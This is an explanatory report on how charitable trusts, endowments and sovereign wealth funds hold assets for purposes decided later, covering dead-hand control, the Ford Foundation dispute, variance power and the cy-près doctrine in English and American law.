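# Trusts, endowments and sovereign wealth funds that hold assets for purposes decided later

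## What it means to hold assets for a purpose decided later

Charitable trusts, endowments and sovereign wealth funds hold assets for decades, sometimes centuries, and people later decide or revise what the assets are for. A charitable trust holds property for a purpose that the law counts as a public benefit, such as schooling or relieving poverty. An endowment is capital that an institution, such as a university or hospital, keeps and invests so that the returns can fund its work indefinitely. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Norway built one of the largest from its oil income. This report uses "custodian" for whoever holds the assets, such as a trustee, a foundation's board or a central bank managing a state's savings. Das, in *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, puts the assets of sovereign wealth funds at about 12% of global GDP, up from 3–4% in 2008. Some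 AI researchers have proposed similar custody for resources that AI systems might gather before people decide how to use them.

### How a trust divides ownership

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, places assets under the control of another, the trustee. The trustee becomes the legal owner but must use the assets for somebody else, the beneficiary, or for a purpose the settlor has named. This is roughly the definition in an international convention that Britain adopted through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*. Under the convention, the assets form a fund separate from the trustee's own property, and the trustee must answer for managing them as the terms require. Where the governing trust law provides for it, as English law does, the trustee's personal creditors and divorcing spouse have no claim on the fund, and assets that the trustee has wrongly sold or mixed with personal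 money can be recovered.

Fiduciary duty requires the legal owner to put the people or purpose they serve ahead of themselves. Under Section 802 of the Utah Code (2019), which follows a model text common in the United States, a trustee must run the trust solely in the beneficiaries' interests. If a trustee buys a house from the trust for personal use, a beneficiary affected by the sale can have it undone even if the price was fair, unless the trust's terms or a court allowed the sale or another listed exception applies.

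All this assumes a beneficiary who can complain. A trust for "education" has none, so English judges long refused to recognise most trusts for purposes. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left the remainder of her estate to whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop should approve. The gift failed because no court could tell what would count as carrying it out, and nobody had the right to demand it. The main exception is charitable trusts, which a public official, usually the attorney general, can enforce in court on the public's behalf.

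### Charity and the privilege of lasting forever

In England and Wales, a purpose is charitable under the *Charities Act 2011* only if it fits one of thirteen descriptions and is for the public benefit, which cannot be presumed. The descriptions include the relief of poverty and amateur sport, and the last covers similar purposes. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute of 2000 for US states, has a shorter but equally open-ended list, which ends with any purpose whose achievement is "beneficial to the community". According to the comments in the Kansas Judicial Council's edition of the code, its drafters traced the categories to an English statute of 1601 and kept the final phrase unchanged because it had proved so adaptable.

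A trust that gives money to the public is not necessarily charitable. Charles Walker, a Texan who died in 2000, directed his executor to sell a tract of land and start a "James Madison Fund", which would grow until it could give every adult American a million dollars. Congress would write the rules for distributing the money. Walker calculated that $1 million at 6% compound interest would need about 346 years, and it would indeed grow to some $570 trillion in that time, enough for 570 million people. In an opinion included in CALI's legal casebook *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, a Texas appeals court held that the fund was not charitable, because enriching individuals regardless of need did not benefit the community as a whole. Since the fund was not charitable and could last indefinitely, it violated the rule against perpetuities.

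That rule is widely misunderstood, as Parachin shows in *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008). It limits how long it may stay uncertain who will be entitled to property, and does not directly limit how long a trust may last. The classic deadline falls twenty-one years after the death of some person who was alive when the gift took effect. In England and Wales, the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* replaced it with a flat 125 years for newer trusts. In most common-law countries outside the United States, once every beneficiary's entitlement is certain, the beneficiaries can agree to end the trust and take the capital, so a settlor there cannot keep a private trust going past the deadline against their wishes.

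A trust for a charitable purpose has no beneficiaries who could do this, and its settlor may order that the capital never be spent. Trusts for non-charitable purposes also lack beneficiaries, but the Uniform Trust Code and most Canadian reform statutes limit them to about 21 years. The lack of beneficiaries therefore cannot fully explain why charitable trusts may keep their capital forever; lawmakers and judges have also chosen to favour charity.

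The usual reason for letting charitable trusts last forever is that they benefit the public. A US federal appeals court, quoted in Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities*, reasoned that they may be perpetual because they serve "objects of permanent interest and benefit to the public". Parachin finds this close to circular, since a trust must benefit the public to count as charitable. Parachin also doubts that the promise of perpetuity increases giving, and objects that every generation gets only the income from the locked-up capital. The objections about circularity and locked-up capital seem right, but the doubt about giving rests on thin evidence. A US study found that states that had relaxed the rule against perpetuities saw no inflow of trust money as a result, and Parachin concedes that this finding may not apply to charity.

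Foundations, endowments and sovereign wealth funds each differ from trusts in their own way. A foundation is an organisation that makes grants or runs programmes from its own fund. Some are trusts, but many are corporations, which own their assets outright, act through a board and are constrained by charity law rather than a trust deed. An endowment is a way of treating money rather than a legal form, so a trust, a foundation or a university can each have one. A sovereign wealth fund usually falls outside charity law. The International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code that 26 countries drew up in 2008, treats the government as the fund's owner, responsible for setting its objectives and appointing its governing body. The code's definition of a sovereign wealth fund excludes money managed for the benefit of individuals. Citizens generally cannot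 sue for the fund as a beneficiary could, even if they think of it as theirs.

### Three ways to leave the future something to decide

Suppose Edith Marlow leaves £100,000 to her home town. She could word the gift in three ways, and people often confuse the results.

She might leave it "for the care of tuberculosis patients in the town". This purpose is fixed, so her trustees can choose the patients and the care but cannot spend the money on asthma instead. If tuberculosis vanishes from the town, a court or regulator can redirect the money to a similar purpose under the doctrine of cy-près (Old French for "as near as possible"). This power arises only once the original purpose has failed, and even then the dead donor's wishes guide the choice, so it does not make every charitable trust open-ended, as some people think. Magallanes, in *Beyond Donor Intent*, describes American judges sifting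 old papers and relatives' testimony to work out what a settlor would have wanted.

Or she might write "for such charitable purposes in the town as my trustees choose", which leaves the purpose open from the first day, within the bounds of charity. English law normally requires a will-maker to decide where the property goes, but in the House of Lords' *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v. Simpson and Ors* (1944), Viscount Simon allowed "one single exception", for charity. The case concerned Caleb Diplock of Sussex, who had left the remainder of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects that his executors should select. "Benevolent" is wider than "charitable", so the executors could have picked something that was not charity, and the whole gift was therefore void. By the time the Court of Appeal ruled this, the executors had paid £262,906 to more than 130 charities. They issued writs to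 get it back, according to *Return Sought*, a 1941 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

American law is more permissive. The comments in the Kansas Judicial Council's edition describe letting trustees choose the charitable purposes as a long-established technique, and a court intervenes only if they fail to choose. Under the Uniform Trust Code, even a gift for "benevolent" purposes is valid, though it can't be enforced for more than about 21 years. Vermont goes further, making the distinction between fixed and open purposes less clear. Under the Vermont Legislature's *Charitable purposes; enforcement*, a trustee authorised by the settlor may select a new purpose when the named one can no longer be completed, without waiting for a court.

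Marlow's remaining option is to give the money outright to the town council, which puts it in a savings fund for future councils to use as they vote. This is a small version of a sovereign wealth fund. Voters, not Marlow, choose the people who will decide how to use the money, and those people can use it for non-charitable purposes such as a tax cut. Only this gift and the one to trustees with a free choice leave the purpose open from the start.

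### Four decisions that somebody has to make

Whichever wording Marlow picks, the arrangement must specify who holds the money, who may set or change its purpose, when it will be spent, and who can make the custodian comply.

To hold the £100,000 under either trust, three trustees might own it jointly and keep it apart from their own savings. Under the gift to the council, the council holds the money and is also the body most tempted to spend it. Sovereign wealth funds face the same problem, and the *Santiago Principles* recommend separating the government that owns a fund from the governing body and from the managers who invest it.

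Authority over the purpose varies far more. For the tuberculosis gift, a court or regulator holds that authority but can use it only if the purpose fails. The trustees with a free choice can switch from a food bank to a museum at their next meeting. A council can change the purpose by a vote, which the next council can reverse.

The timing of spending strongly influences what purpose a fund can serve. If the £100,000 fund earns 4% a year after inflation and the trustees spend only the income, they have £4,000 a year, which can pay for home visits but not for building a clinic. If they may spend the capital, they can spend the full £100,000, but only once. The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* generally allows a charity's founding terms to require trustees to reinvest all the income for at most 21 years. If they do so for the full 21 years, the fund grows to about £228,000, but it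 helps no patients during that time.

Charitable gifts are weakest in enforcement, because no single tuberculosis patient owns a share of the fund. In the United States the attorney general can sue, as can people with a special interest in the trust, and the Uniform Trust Code adds the settlor, whom the older rule shut out. Marlow is dead, so in practice her gift depends on an official noticing that something is wrong, which can take a long time. Joseph How, a ship's master from Portland, Maine, died in 1870 and left an estate of about $1,500 to found a home for poor seamen. Maine's highest court upheld the trust in 1912, but nobody entered the decree, and the estate lay forgotten for some 25 years, as CALI's casebook recounts. It would probably have stayed forgotten if How had not bought shares in a friend's Chicago leather company, which prospered. The share certificate had been lost, but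 by the 1950s the estate was worth more than $300,000. Auditors and voters hold a council to account for its fund, and judges can intervene only if a law sets terms for the fund.

### Fidelity, dead-hand control and capture

Fidelity is how closely a custodian's use of the assets follows the founding terms, or the decisions made by the procedure those terms set out. If the purpose was left open, a council that votes properly on Marlow's money is faithful whatever it buys. Dead-hand control occurs when later people are bound by instructions that the author can no longer revise. Capture occurs when people gain real control of a fund and use it for their own ends.

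It is hard for one design to do well on all three because they conflict. If the town has only two tuberculosis patients one year, both already in good public care, and the trustees still spend £4,000 of the tuberculosis gift on them, their fidelity is perfect but most of the money is wasted because of the dead hand. The same conflict arises with larger gifts. Beryl Buck died in 1975 leaving stock worth $7 million for Marin County, California, and by 1980 it was worth more than $260 million. Magallanes argues that keeping such a sum for charities operating in one wealthy county gave up good it could have done nearby.

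If Marlow's trustees have a free choice, the dead hand constrains them less. But one trustee might run the local theatre, and the trustees might vote it £4,000 every year. The theatre trustee would have broken the duty of loyalty, but checking the grants against the terms wouldn't reveal this, because the arts are a charitable purpose. Somebody would have to notice the trustee's connection to the theatre. Marlow could have guarded against this by requiring her old hospital to approve each grant. That would make capture harder, but it would also bring back the dead hand in another form, since a hospital she picked could veto what the town needs decades later, or could close and leave nobody to approve grants.

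The council's version restricts future decisions the least and is the easiest to raid. A council could spend the whole £100,000 on resurfacing the high street a month before an election, and it would be hard to say whether that was capture or ordinary democracy. A rule limiting withdrawals to £4,000 a year would prevent this, but it would also stop a later council from spending more than that after a flood.

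## How tightly founders bind the people who come after them

Founders who distrust their successors can leave instructions that those successors have no power to change. This control is called the "dead hand", from "mortmain", a legal word for land that had passed to the Church or another permanent institution and so never came back on the market. By the nineteenth century a great deal of English wealth was under such instructions. According to the pamphlet *Lands and Property in Mortmain*, Lord Brougham's commission of inquiry reported on 29,000 endowed charities and missed many more. In 1863 Gladstone put the charities' income at £3 million a year.

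### The case against the dead hand

Turgot, who later ran France's finances, wrote the 1757 article *Foundation* for the French *Encyclopédie* to discourage new foundations and end the "superstitious respect" people had for old ones. He used the word for any fund that had to serve its founder's purpose forever, such as one that paid for a poorhouse, a college or masses for the dead.

He argued that founders rarely understand the problem they want to solve. He thought free food encourages people to stop working, and that this was why misery was most widespread in Spain and parts of Italy, where convents fed the poor at their gates. This is the weakest part of the article, because alms may have been plentiful there because so many people were poor.

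Turgot's account of how institutions decay is much better. He observes that a first-time visitor to a hospital ward feels horror and pity, while the staff hand out food and medicine mechanically and chat over the groans. A guaranteed income makes this worse, since nobody has to earn it. Inspectors also grow idle or take a share of the proceeds, so they need inspecting too. Inflation also reduced the value of gifts that founders had fixed in money. A pound had once meant twelve ounces of silver, but by Turgot's day it was worth less than a seventy-third of that. Hospitals that lost income this way removed beds while keeping their chaplains.

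Turgot argued that even an honest and solvent foundation would outlive its use, because needs change. Europe still had many leper hospitals although leprosy had almost vanished. Some people lived off them, and governments put off the formalities of closing them. Turgot wanted the state to be free to redirect or abolish any foundation. For local needs he preferred voluntary subscriptions, because subscribers stop paying if somebody diverts the money. One such scheme, in Bayeux, found work for the town's able-bodied beggars.

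A power to change the purpose would have dealt with the problem of the leper hospitals, but it would do nothing about bored ward staff whose income is safe however badly they work. That problem can be solved only if the fund can run out.

In an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, John Stuart Mill defended Parliament's right to redirect old endowments, provided it compensated the people then living off them. By 1869 he considered that argument won. In "Endowments" (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*), he pointed to an inconsistency in the law. Owners could tie up property for their heirs for only about a generation, yet people called it robbery to disobey the founder of a religious or charitable endowment even after several centuries.

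The judges were slower to change their minds. In 1859 Sir John Romilly, one of England's most senior judges, said the Chancery court would not modernise even a charitable trust of the "most useless description", according to History Today's *Good for Nothing*. Hobhouse's *The dead hand* (1880) collected his public addresses against this attitude, including one on how charitable endowments affect pauperism. The Spectator's reviewer that March summarised his thesis as saying that dead people's wishes should not stand in the way of the living. The reviewer thought Hobhouse perhaps overstated it, but saw little danger that England would soon give founders' wishes too little weight.

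Unlike most of the critics, Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, had a large foundation of his own. In 1928 he told its trustees that people in their position tend to hoard capital, and that organisations that continue indefinitely become bureaucratic and perfunctory. "Coming generations can be relied upon to provide for their own needs," he wrote in a letter quoted by his grandson Peter Ascoli in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. In two magazine essays of 1929 he added that nobody could know what the United States would need in five hundred years, and that donors insult trustees by forbidding them to spend the capital.

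Rosenwald's proposals were less absolute than his slogans. He suggested letting trustees spend up to 5 or 10 percent of the capital in a year, on top of the income. In a birthday message printed by the Jewish news agency JTA, he accepted endowments for colleges and other institutions that need continuity, as long as the trustees could draw on the capital when they had to.

### What the founders' defenders can answer

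Donors may give less if they expect later people to ignore their terms. Hobhouse replied that the Reformation began with widespread attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. This shows that giving can survive confiscation, but not how confiscation affected it, because religion and wealth also changed greatly in those years. Bernhard Osterlonk, one of Rosenwald's correspondents, made the opposing case well, writing that many donors care less about the gift than about a monument to themselves, and that the main attraction is a fund that carries their name forever.

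Osterlonk was probably right about some donors. But a fund can keep a donor's name after its purpose has changed, and a donor who insists that her terms hold for fifty years after her death may not care much whether they still hold after two hundred. There is little evidence that donors give more because terms are perpetual, as Parachin's discussion of the American trust data showed. At most, the argument from incentives supports keeping a donor's terms for a long time, but not forever.

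Mill defended endowments against some reformers who, by 1869, had gone further than he liked. One of them, a Mr Fitch, wanted to make it illegal to leave money for public objects except through a body under public control. Mill thought this would hand education and charity to whoever held a majority in Parliament. His example was a man whom the newspapers were mocking for leaving money for a hospital for sick animals. Mill wrote that no such hospital existed in Europe and that a person willing to pay for one came along once in several centuries. He argued that nobody would ever try the idea if gifts were valid only when most people approved of them.

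This is a real problem for Turgot's subscriptions, which depend on finding enough living people who already care. But Mill concluded only that the founder's terms should hold for as long as a person can reasonably foresee, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, after which the state could change the purpose as it saw fit. Until then, the state could step in only to prevent a clear public harm, and even then it should keep any change close to the original gift. If a founder's cash handouts were demoralising a neighbourhood, for example, the money might go to a school for the same people's children. After the term ended, any new purpose had to be permanent, so that ministers short of cash could not spend the fund on current expenses.

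Mill expected that a good but unusual practice would often become ordinary within half a century or a century. That seems optimistic for a small religious sect, which may be no more popular after a century than it was at the start. Such a sect has reason to want longer protection than Mill would give it, because his scheme would then give control of its money to the majority it needed protection from.

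He also defended endowments as experiments that should run until the trial is complete. The political philosopher Rob Reich develops this idea in *Just Giving* (2018). Companies need customers and politicians need votes, so both struggle to pay for work that may fail or take decades. Foundations don't answer to customers or voters, and Reich argues that this otherwise troubling freedom lets them test social policies over long periods and offer the successful ones to the public. An experiment needs steady money and a protected purpose while it lasts. But the argument doesn't justify funding it after the results are in, and a foundation that never has to report results can describe any project as an experiment.

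The best reason for a permanent fund came from A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, who told Rosenwald he was less certain that future generations would be as generous as the present one. If Lowell was right, it makes sense to save some capital for them. But people who cannot count on new gifts need money they can use for their own problems, and a purpose fixed two centuries earlier may not help them. Lowell's worry therefore supports making the fund last long after the founder's instructions expire.

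### Narrow purposes

The simplest way for founders to bind their successors is to name one specific use, as in Edith Marlow's tuberculosis gift, and leave any change to cy-près once that use has failed. Bryan Mullanphy, a mayor of St. Louis, left a fund to help emigrants passing through the city to settle in the west. Families often got stranded there while assembling a wagon and supplies, until the railway came. Rosenwald complained that thousands of dollars were lying unused in a vault because the terms allowed no other use.

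The trigger for change is the weak point, because a purpose rarely fails on a particular day. If a few stranded travellers still turned up each year, cautious trustees could say that the fund still had work to do, and any staff would have a strong incentive to agree. The device works best where the need, such as the upkeep of a particular building, is likely to last and is easy to recognise.

### Broad purposes and the Ford dispute

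By contrast, American donors of the early twentieth century left their purposes very broad. The Rockefeller Foundation's was "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world", and Andrews, in *Foundations 20 viewpoints*, describes such latitude as not unusual for the large endowments of the period. A clause this broad cannot go out of date and lets trustees change course whenever they like, but it gives a donor who dislikes their choices very little basis for objecting.

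The Ford Foundation is the best-known test of whether anyone can betray a purpose this broad. According to Automotive History's *May 8, 1956*, its mission in 1936 was "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, chaired the foundation until 1956 and stayed on as a trustee until he resigned in a letter dated 11 December 1976, which became front-page news the following month.

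In the passage of his letter that drew press attention, Ford called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and said he found little recognition of this. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns for donor intent, treats the letter as proof that the foundation had abandoned free enterprise and Detroit, but the letter was milder than that. In the passage reproduced in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, Ford denied thinking that everyone in philanthropy was a socialist, and suggested that trustees and staff examine their obligations to the economic system that had paid for them.

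Ford also complained, more practically, that with half the income the foundation was still working on as many problems as ten or fifteen years earlier, and he suspected that it was covering some of them thinly. Stars and Stripes (1977) found programme officers who agreed that there were too many programmes. Many officers also said that if Ford felt so strongly, he should have stayed on the board and changed things.

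The family also had a local grievance. Capital Research Center recounts that Benson Ford asked the foundation three times to help the Henry Ford Hospital, which served Detroit's poor and was short of cash, and was refused each time. When Henry Ford II asked, the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, told him that hospitals were not part of the programme. Henry's wife, Cristina, then reminded Bundy that "the old man" had left the foundation three billion dollars instead of giving it to his own children. The hospital eventually got $100 million after another trustee, Robert McNamara, persuaded Bundy, who made clear that the grant would be the last.

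Both the refusal and the grant fit the 1936 wording. A hospital for the poor serves the public welfare, but so do many other things the money could have paid for. The mission did not mention free enterprise or Detroit. To show that the trustees had broken its terms, someone would have had to find money going to their private benefit or to something that was not charitable.

Donor-intent campaigners can answer that the written terms are only part of what a founder wants, and that trustees who know the rest should respect it. In this case, though, it is hard to decide whose wishes count. Joel Fleishman, writing for HistPhil (2018), notes that Henry Ford II appointed the committee that drafted the Ford Foundation's mission and played the dominant part in choosing the senior officers who later led it. Fleishman was responding to Adam Meyerson, who preferred to call the affair "donor neglect".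 On either account, it is difficult to call what happened a betrayal, because the officers were either carrying out a programme Ford II had helped to design or had no settled intention to violate.

By this report's definition of fidelity, the foundation was faithful to its purpose. The trustees made the decision, as the terms allowed, and Ford lost an argument among them that he could have continued. He may still have been right that they were spreading the money too thinly. The quarrel still did harm. According to an essay in Fortune (2024) on the reconciliation between the family and the foundation, the foundation's reputation suffered and some of the family felt alienated from its legacy.

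### Closing dates

A founder who fears this kind of drift can order the trustees to spend everything by a certain date. George Peabody gave his foundation of 1867 a limit of fifty years, according to Capital Research Center (1998). John D. Rockefeller hesitated over a perpetual endowment for an educational project because "forever is a long, long time". In *Forever is a Long Time*, Thelin and Trollinger (2010) start from this remark to argue against assuming that university endowments must be permanent.

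Rosenwald's version was the strictest of these. His trustees chose the projects, but they had to spend both capital and interest within 25 years of his death, and none of them except Rosenwald and the fund's director could serve more than six years in a row. Granat (2003), in *America’s “Give While You Live” Philanthropist*, records that the fund closed early, in 1948, sixteen years after he died.

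People have favored time limits on giving for opposite reasons. Rosenwald wanted to leave later generations free to make their own choices. The banker Felix Warburg, responding to him in JTA's *Warburg and Percy Straus Advocate Elasticity in Welfare Foundations* (1929), liked giving during one's lifetime because it ensured that one's intentions were followed. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent* presents the industrialist John M. Olin as a donor who followed Rosenwald's model and, as its title suggests, values a closing date as a way to keep a foundation faithful to its donor's wishes. Both reasons make sense, because a short-lived foundation can employ people who knew the founder and leaves no instructions for later generations.

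Trustees can still drift from the founder's purpose before a closing date, and the date can come at a bad time. If a programme needs thirty years and the fund has twenty-five, somebody else must pay for the rest. A closing date also removes the reserve that Lowell wanted to keep for less generous generations. Few donors have set one. In 1969 Representative Wright Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting new foundations to 25 years beyond the donor's death, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Ascoli concludes that his grandfather's crusade had little real impact.

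### Variance power

In 1914 Frederick Goff, a Cleveland banker, set up the Cleveland Foundation, the first community foundation. A community foundation manages funds from many donors for the benefit of one area. Donors to Goff's foundation could name a purpose, but they agreed that a committee, some of whose members were appointed by public officials, could redirect the money if that purpose became obsolete or impractical. The committee didn't have to wait for the purpose to fail completely. This power to redirect gifts is called the variance power, and under US tax rules community foundations are now expected to have it. The rules say it applies when a restriction has become unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or inconsistent with the community's charitable needs.

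Suppose Edith Marlow had left her £100,000 for tuberculosis patients to a foundation with such a clause. When only two patients remained, both in good public care, the board could have voted to spend the money on asthma. Nobody would have had to show a court that the purpose had failed, or guess what Marlow would have wanted. She would have known about the power when she made the gift, so her heirs would find it hard to complain of a broken promise.

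The weak point is that the same board judges whether the trigger has occurred and decides where the money goes next. The phrase "inconsistent with the community's needs" is vague enough to cover a gift the board merely finds dull. A clinic that had relied on Marlow's £4,000 a year could lose it to a project the board prefers. A cautious board may instead leave money in an outdated purpose to protect its reputation, since every use of the power may deter the next donor. Goff's public appointments reduce the first danger somewhat, but only if the officials choose well.

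### How often do funds drift?

The arguments on both sides rest almost entirely on cases, often the same ones. Rosenwald cited Mullanphy's travellers and a loan fund that Benjamin Franklin had set up for young craftsmen, as did Hart in *How to Give Wisely*. Hart admitted that social critics get "a great deal of enjoyment" from the failures of well-meaning millionaires. Such cases prove that a narrow purpose can go badly wrong, but they can't show how often this happens, because people rarely write essays about successes such as an almshouse that has housed the elderly for three hundred years.

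Brougham's commissioners had something closer to a census, but a count of charities does not show how many had strayed from their terms. Thelin and Trollinger cite several 2009 studies on foundations with limited lives, including one on how family foundations choose between a fixed term and perpetuity, which is a different question from whether perpetual foundations follow their founders' wishes.

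To measure drift properly, a researcher would need to compare the spending of a random sample of old funds, including defunct ones, with their original terms decade by decade. This would be feasible for funds with narrow purposes. For example, a hospital endowment that now pays only for chaplains has plainly drifted. But almost any grant would fit the terms of a foundation devoted to the well-being of mankind, so the researcher would have to compare its grants with the founder's private opinions instead. For the Ford Foundation, critics would first have to decide whether to use Henry Ford's opinions or his grandson's.

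## Changing a charity's purpose: the cy-près doctrine

In 1934 Missouri's highest court let St. Louis spend Bryan Mullanphy's idle fund for stranded emigrants on other municipal purposes. The court used cy-près, the power to redirect a charity whose purpose has failed. In *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, Ryan (2023) traces how American judges came to accept the doctrine after long rejecting it. The study covers more than 1,300 decisions, including the one on the St. Louis fund.

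### How a case proceeds

A cy-près case starts with a petition, usually from the trustees, or from the directors if the charity is a corporation. They must normally notify the attorney general, who can argue for or against the change. Magallanes notes that the attorney general and other interested parties can also bring the case. The founder's relatives often oppose the change because they may inherit the money if the trust fails. According to *Keeping Promises and Meeting Needs* (Tait, 2018), 49 states have extended the same procedure to restricted funds held by nonprofit corporations, so a university can use it for an old scholarship endowment.

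The court first checks that the trust is charitable. Charles Walker's plan to give every adult American a million dollars failed this test. According to CALI's casebook, the Texas attorney general asked for cy-près and the trial court granted it. The appeals court then held that the fund was not a charity, so there was no charitable gift to redirect.

The petitioner must then show that the purpose has failed, which traditionally meant that it had become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Tait finds that courts read "impossible" literally, so it covers a gift for curing polio after the disease has gone, or a gift to a hospital that has closed. "Impracticable" is much vaguer. *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a state-by-state table from 2005, lists a 1976 California ruling that the obstacle must be permanent and a 1993 Colorado ruling that required only "reasonable difficulty" in achieving the donor's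 general aim.

The founder's intention is the hardest requirement to establish. Under the traditional rule, the court must find that she had a general charitable intention, meaning that she would rather see the money go to a similar cause than see the gift fail. If she cared only about the one project, the gift fails and the money usually goes back to her estate. Founders rarely expect their plans to fail, so they rarely leave direct evidence of what they would have wanted, and judges have to infer it. A founder who left nearly everything to charity probably had a general charitable intention. If she named somebody else to receive the money should her plan fail (a "gift over"), courts usually follow that instruction and refuse cy-près.

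These signs can produce harsh results. In 1963 Connecticut's highest court refused to redirect a fund for Jewish people in the founder's native Poland, whose community the Nazis had destroyed, because it found no general intention. The founder may have wanted to help survivors elsewhere, but that possibility was not enough to show such an intention.

Courts also disagree about what evidence they may consider. A Maryland woman left 80% of her estate to Gallaudet University and 20% to a nursing home run by the Daughters of the American Revolution, but the Daughters did not run a nursing home. She told her lawyer to give everything to Gallaudet instead, but never made the change formally. The trial court refused to consider what she had told the lawyer. An appeals court ruled that this was an error, and in 1999 the Daughters lost. Courts in most states looked only at the document, an approach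 that might well have given the Daughters the money.

If the petitioner gets this far, the court chooses a new purpose, sometimes after asking a court officer to draft a scheme. Under the old formula, the new purpose had to be "as near as possible" to the founder's, but under the latest Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, it need only be "reasonably similar". Ryan found that courts generally moved tuberculosis money to respiratory illness and polio money to childhood illness. If Edith Marlow's town ran out of tuberculosis patients, a court could therefore choose asthma more easily than a museum.

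A court may judge how close a new use is to the original gift by something other than the gift's subject. In 1994 a Delaware court rejected a plan to spend one of the du Pont family's gifts on a rehabilitation centre at a new location. It held that the donor's central aim had been to create a living monument to his family on the site of the family home.

### Changing the purpose or only the administration

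Suppose Marlow had also ordered her trustees to keep the £100,000 in the shares of one railway, and the railway was now failing. Selling the shares would change how the trust was run but not its purpose, so in an American court the trustees would ask for equitable deviation instead of cy-près. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) sets out the usual test. The trustees must show that obeying the term is impossible or illegal, or that, because of circumstances the founder neither knew of nor anticipated, obeying it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. They do not have to prove a general charitable intention.

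This gives the parties reason to dispute the boundary, since a petitioner who gets a term treated as merely administrative avoids the question on which many cy-près cases fail. Some terms could be classed either way. If a donor pays for a children's hospital on a named street, the street may be an incidental detail or her reason for making the gift.

*Confusing Cy Près* (Ryan, 2023) used the same body of cases to examine how well judges distinguish cy-près from deviation, and found that they do it badly. Sarah Waldeck, reviewing the study for Jotwell, reports that judges seldom applied cy-près to administrative terms but were far more likely to apply deviation to terms that set the purpose. When they applied deviation in this way, a founder's purpose could change without anyone asking whether the founder would have accepted a substitute.

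### From Roman games to American courts

The problem is much older than the doctrine's French name. A Roman city received a legacy to pay for yearly games in the donor's memory when such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus, whose answer survives in Justinian's *Digest*, thought it unjust to give the money back to the heirs. He wanted the heirs and the leading citizens to work out a lawful way of preserving the man's memory. Modern courts seldom give heirs such a role, although an Indiana statute lets a living heir tell the judge what they would like done with the property.

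Medieval English donors gave partly to save their souls. On one theory, cy-près developed so that an unforeseen problem with a gift would not keep its donor out of heaven. Charities were poorly supervised, because only a "visitor" acting for the founder could check on them, and visitors did so only sporadically. The Statute of Charitable Uses of 1601 therefore let the chancellor send special commissions to investigate abuses.

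English law developed two kinds of cy-près. Judges used one to carry out the donor's intention as closely as they could. The Crown used the other, prerogative cy-près, to choose a use for gifts that were illegal or too vague, and it could ignore what the donor had wanted. In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), a donor had left money for Jewish education, which the law then forbade, and the money went to support a Christian preacher instead.

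Even some English judges disliked the results. Lopez quotes one who said in 1798 that cy-près "ought never again to be mentioned in this Court". American judges called it "odious" and "obnoxious", and many rejected both kinds, although only the royal kind allowed anyone to ignore the donor's wishes. In 1852 Connecticut's highest court struck down a fund for "indigent pious young men" training as ministers, because it thought only cy-près could save the gift and the state did not have the doctrine.

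In 1819 the US Supreme Court misread the history of charitable trusts and held that they owed their existence to the 1601 statute. Virginia had repealed that statute, so a gift there to a Baptist association failed. The Court corrected itself in 1844, in a case about the will of Stephen Girard, but some state courts kept refusing to enforce charitable trusts for years.

American jurisdictions mostly accepted cy-près between 1900 and 1950, when 21 of them expressly applied it for the first time. Ryan connects this with the growth of industrial fortunes, the hope that charities would save governments money, and less reverence for individual property after the misery of the slums and the Depression. All three probably helped, though none is easy to test. In a survey of state law, Ryan still found no form of cy-près in Alaska.

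### Two modern tests

Under section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, in the version reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres*, a court can change a charity's purpose when that purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The code's drafters added "wasteful" in 2000. It covers a fund so much larger than its purpose requires that it would be imprudent not to widen the purpose. Courts had occasionally dealt with absurd gifts before then, and one changed the terms of a fund that gave every young woman at Bryn Mawr College a baked potato at each meal.

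When one of these grounds applies, the trust does not fail, and the property does not return to the founder or their heirs. These two clauses largely replace the old search for intention with the code's presumption that the founder had a general charitable intention, which an opponent of the change has to rebut. The court may then direct the money to a use "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes", a looser standard than "as near as possible".

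The remaining subsection covers clauses that give the money to a person or other non-charity if the purpose fails. Such a clause overrides the court's power only if the property is returning to a founder who is still alive, or if the trust is less than 21 years old when the clause takes effect. Some states have changed the 21-year limit, such as Arkansas to 30 years and Maine to 50.

England's Charities Act 2011 has a longer list of grounds for changing a purpose and depends less on the purpose having failed. *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (Zacaroli, 2022), a High Court judgment about the National Fund, a debt-repayment charity, sets out the wording of section 62. The section applies if trustees have fulfilled the purpose as far as they can, or cannot carry it out according to the donor's directions and the spirit of the gift. It also applies if the purpose uses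 only part of the money, which overlaps with the American ground that a purpose is "wasteful". A court may also combine funds that would work better together, or change a purpose tied to an area or class of people that is no longer suitable.

The last group of grounds in section 62 is the broadest. It covers purposes that others now adequately provide for, purposes that have stopped being charitable in law, and purposes that are no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the money. For the last of these, as for several other grounds, the judge weighs the spirit of the gift against present social and economic conditions. English judges take the "spirit" to mean the basic intention behind a gift rather than its wording, and they look for it in letters and other evidence from the time of the gift.

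Section 67 then governs the choice of a new purpose. The court or the Charity Commission must consider the spirit of the gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purpose, and the need for a purpose that suits current conditions. The section does not rank these, so a judge can prefer a more useful purpose to a slightly closer one. The American code gives no comparable list.

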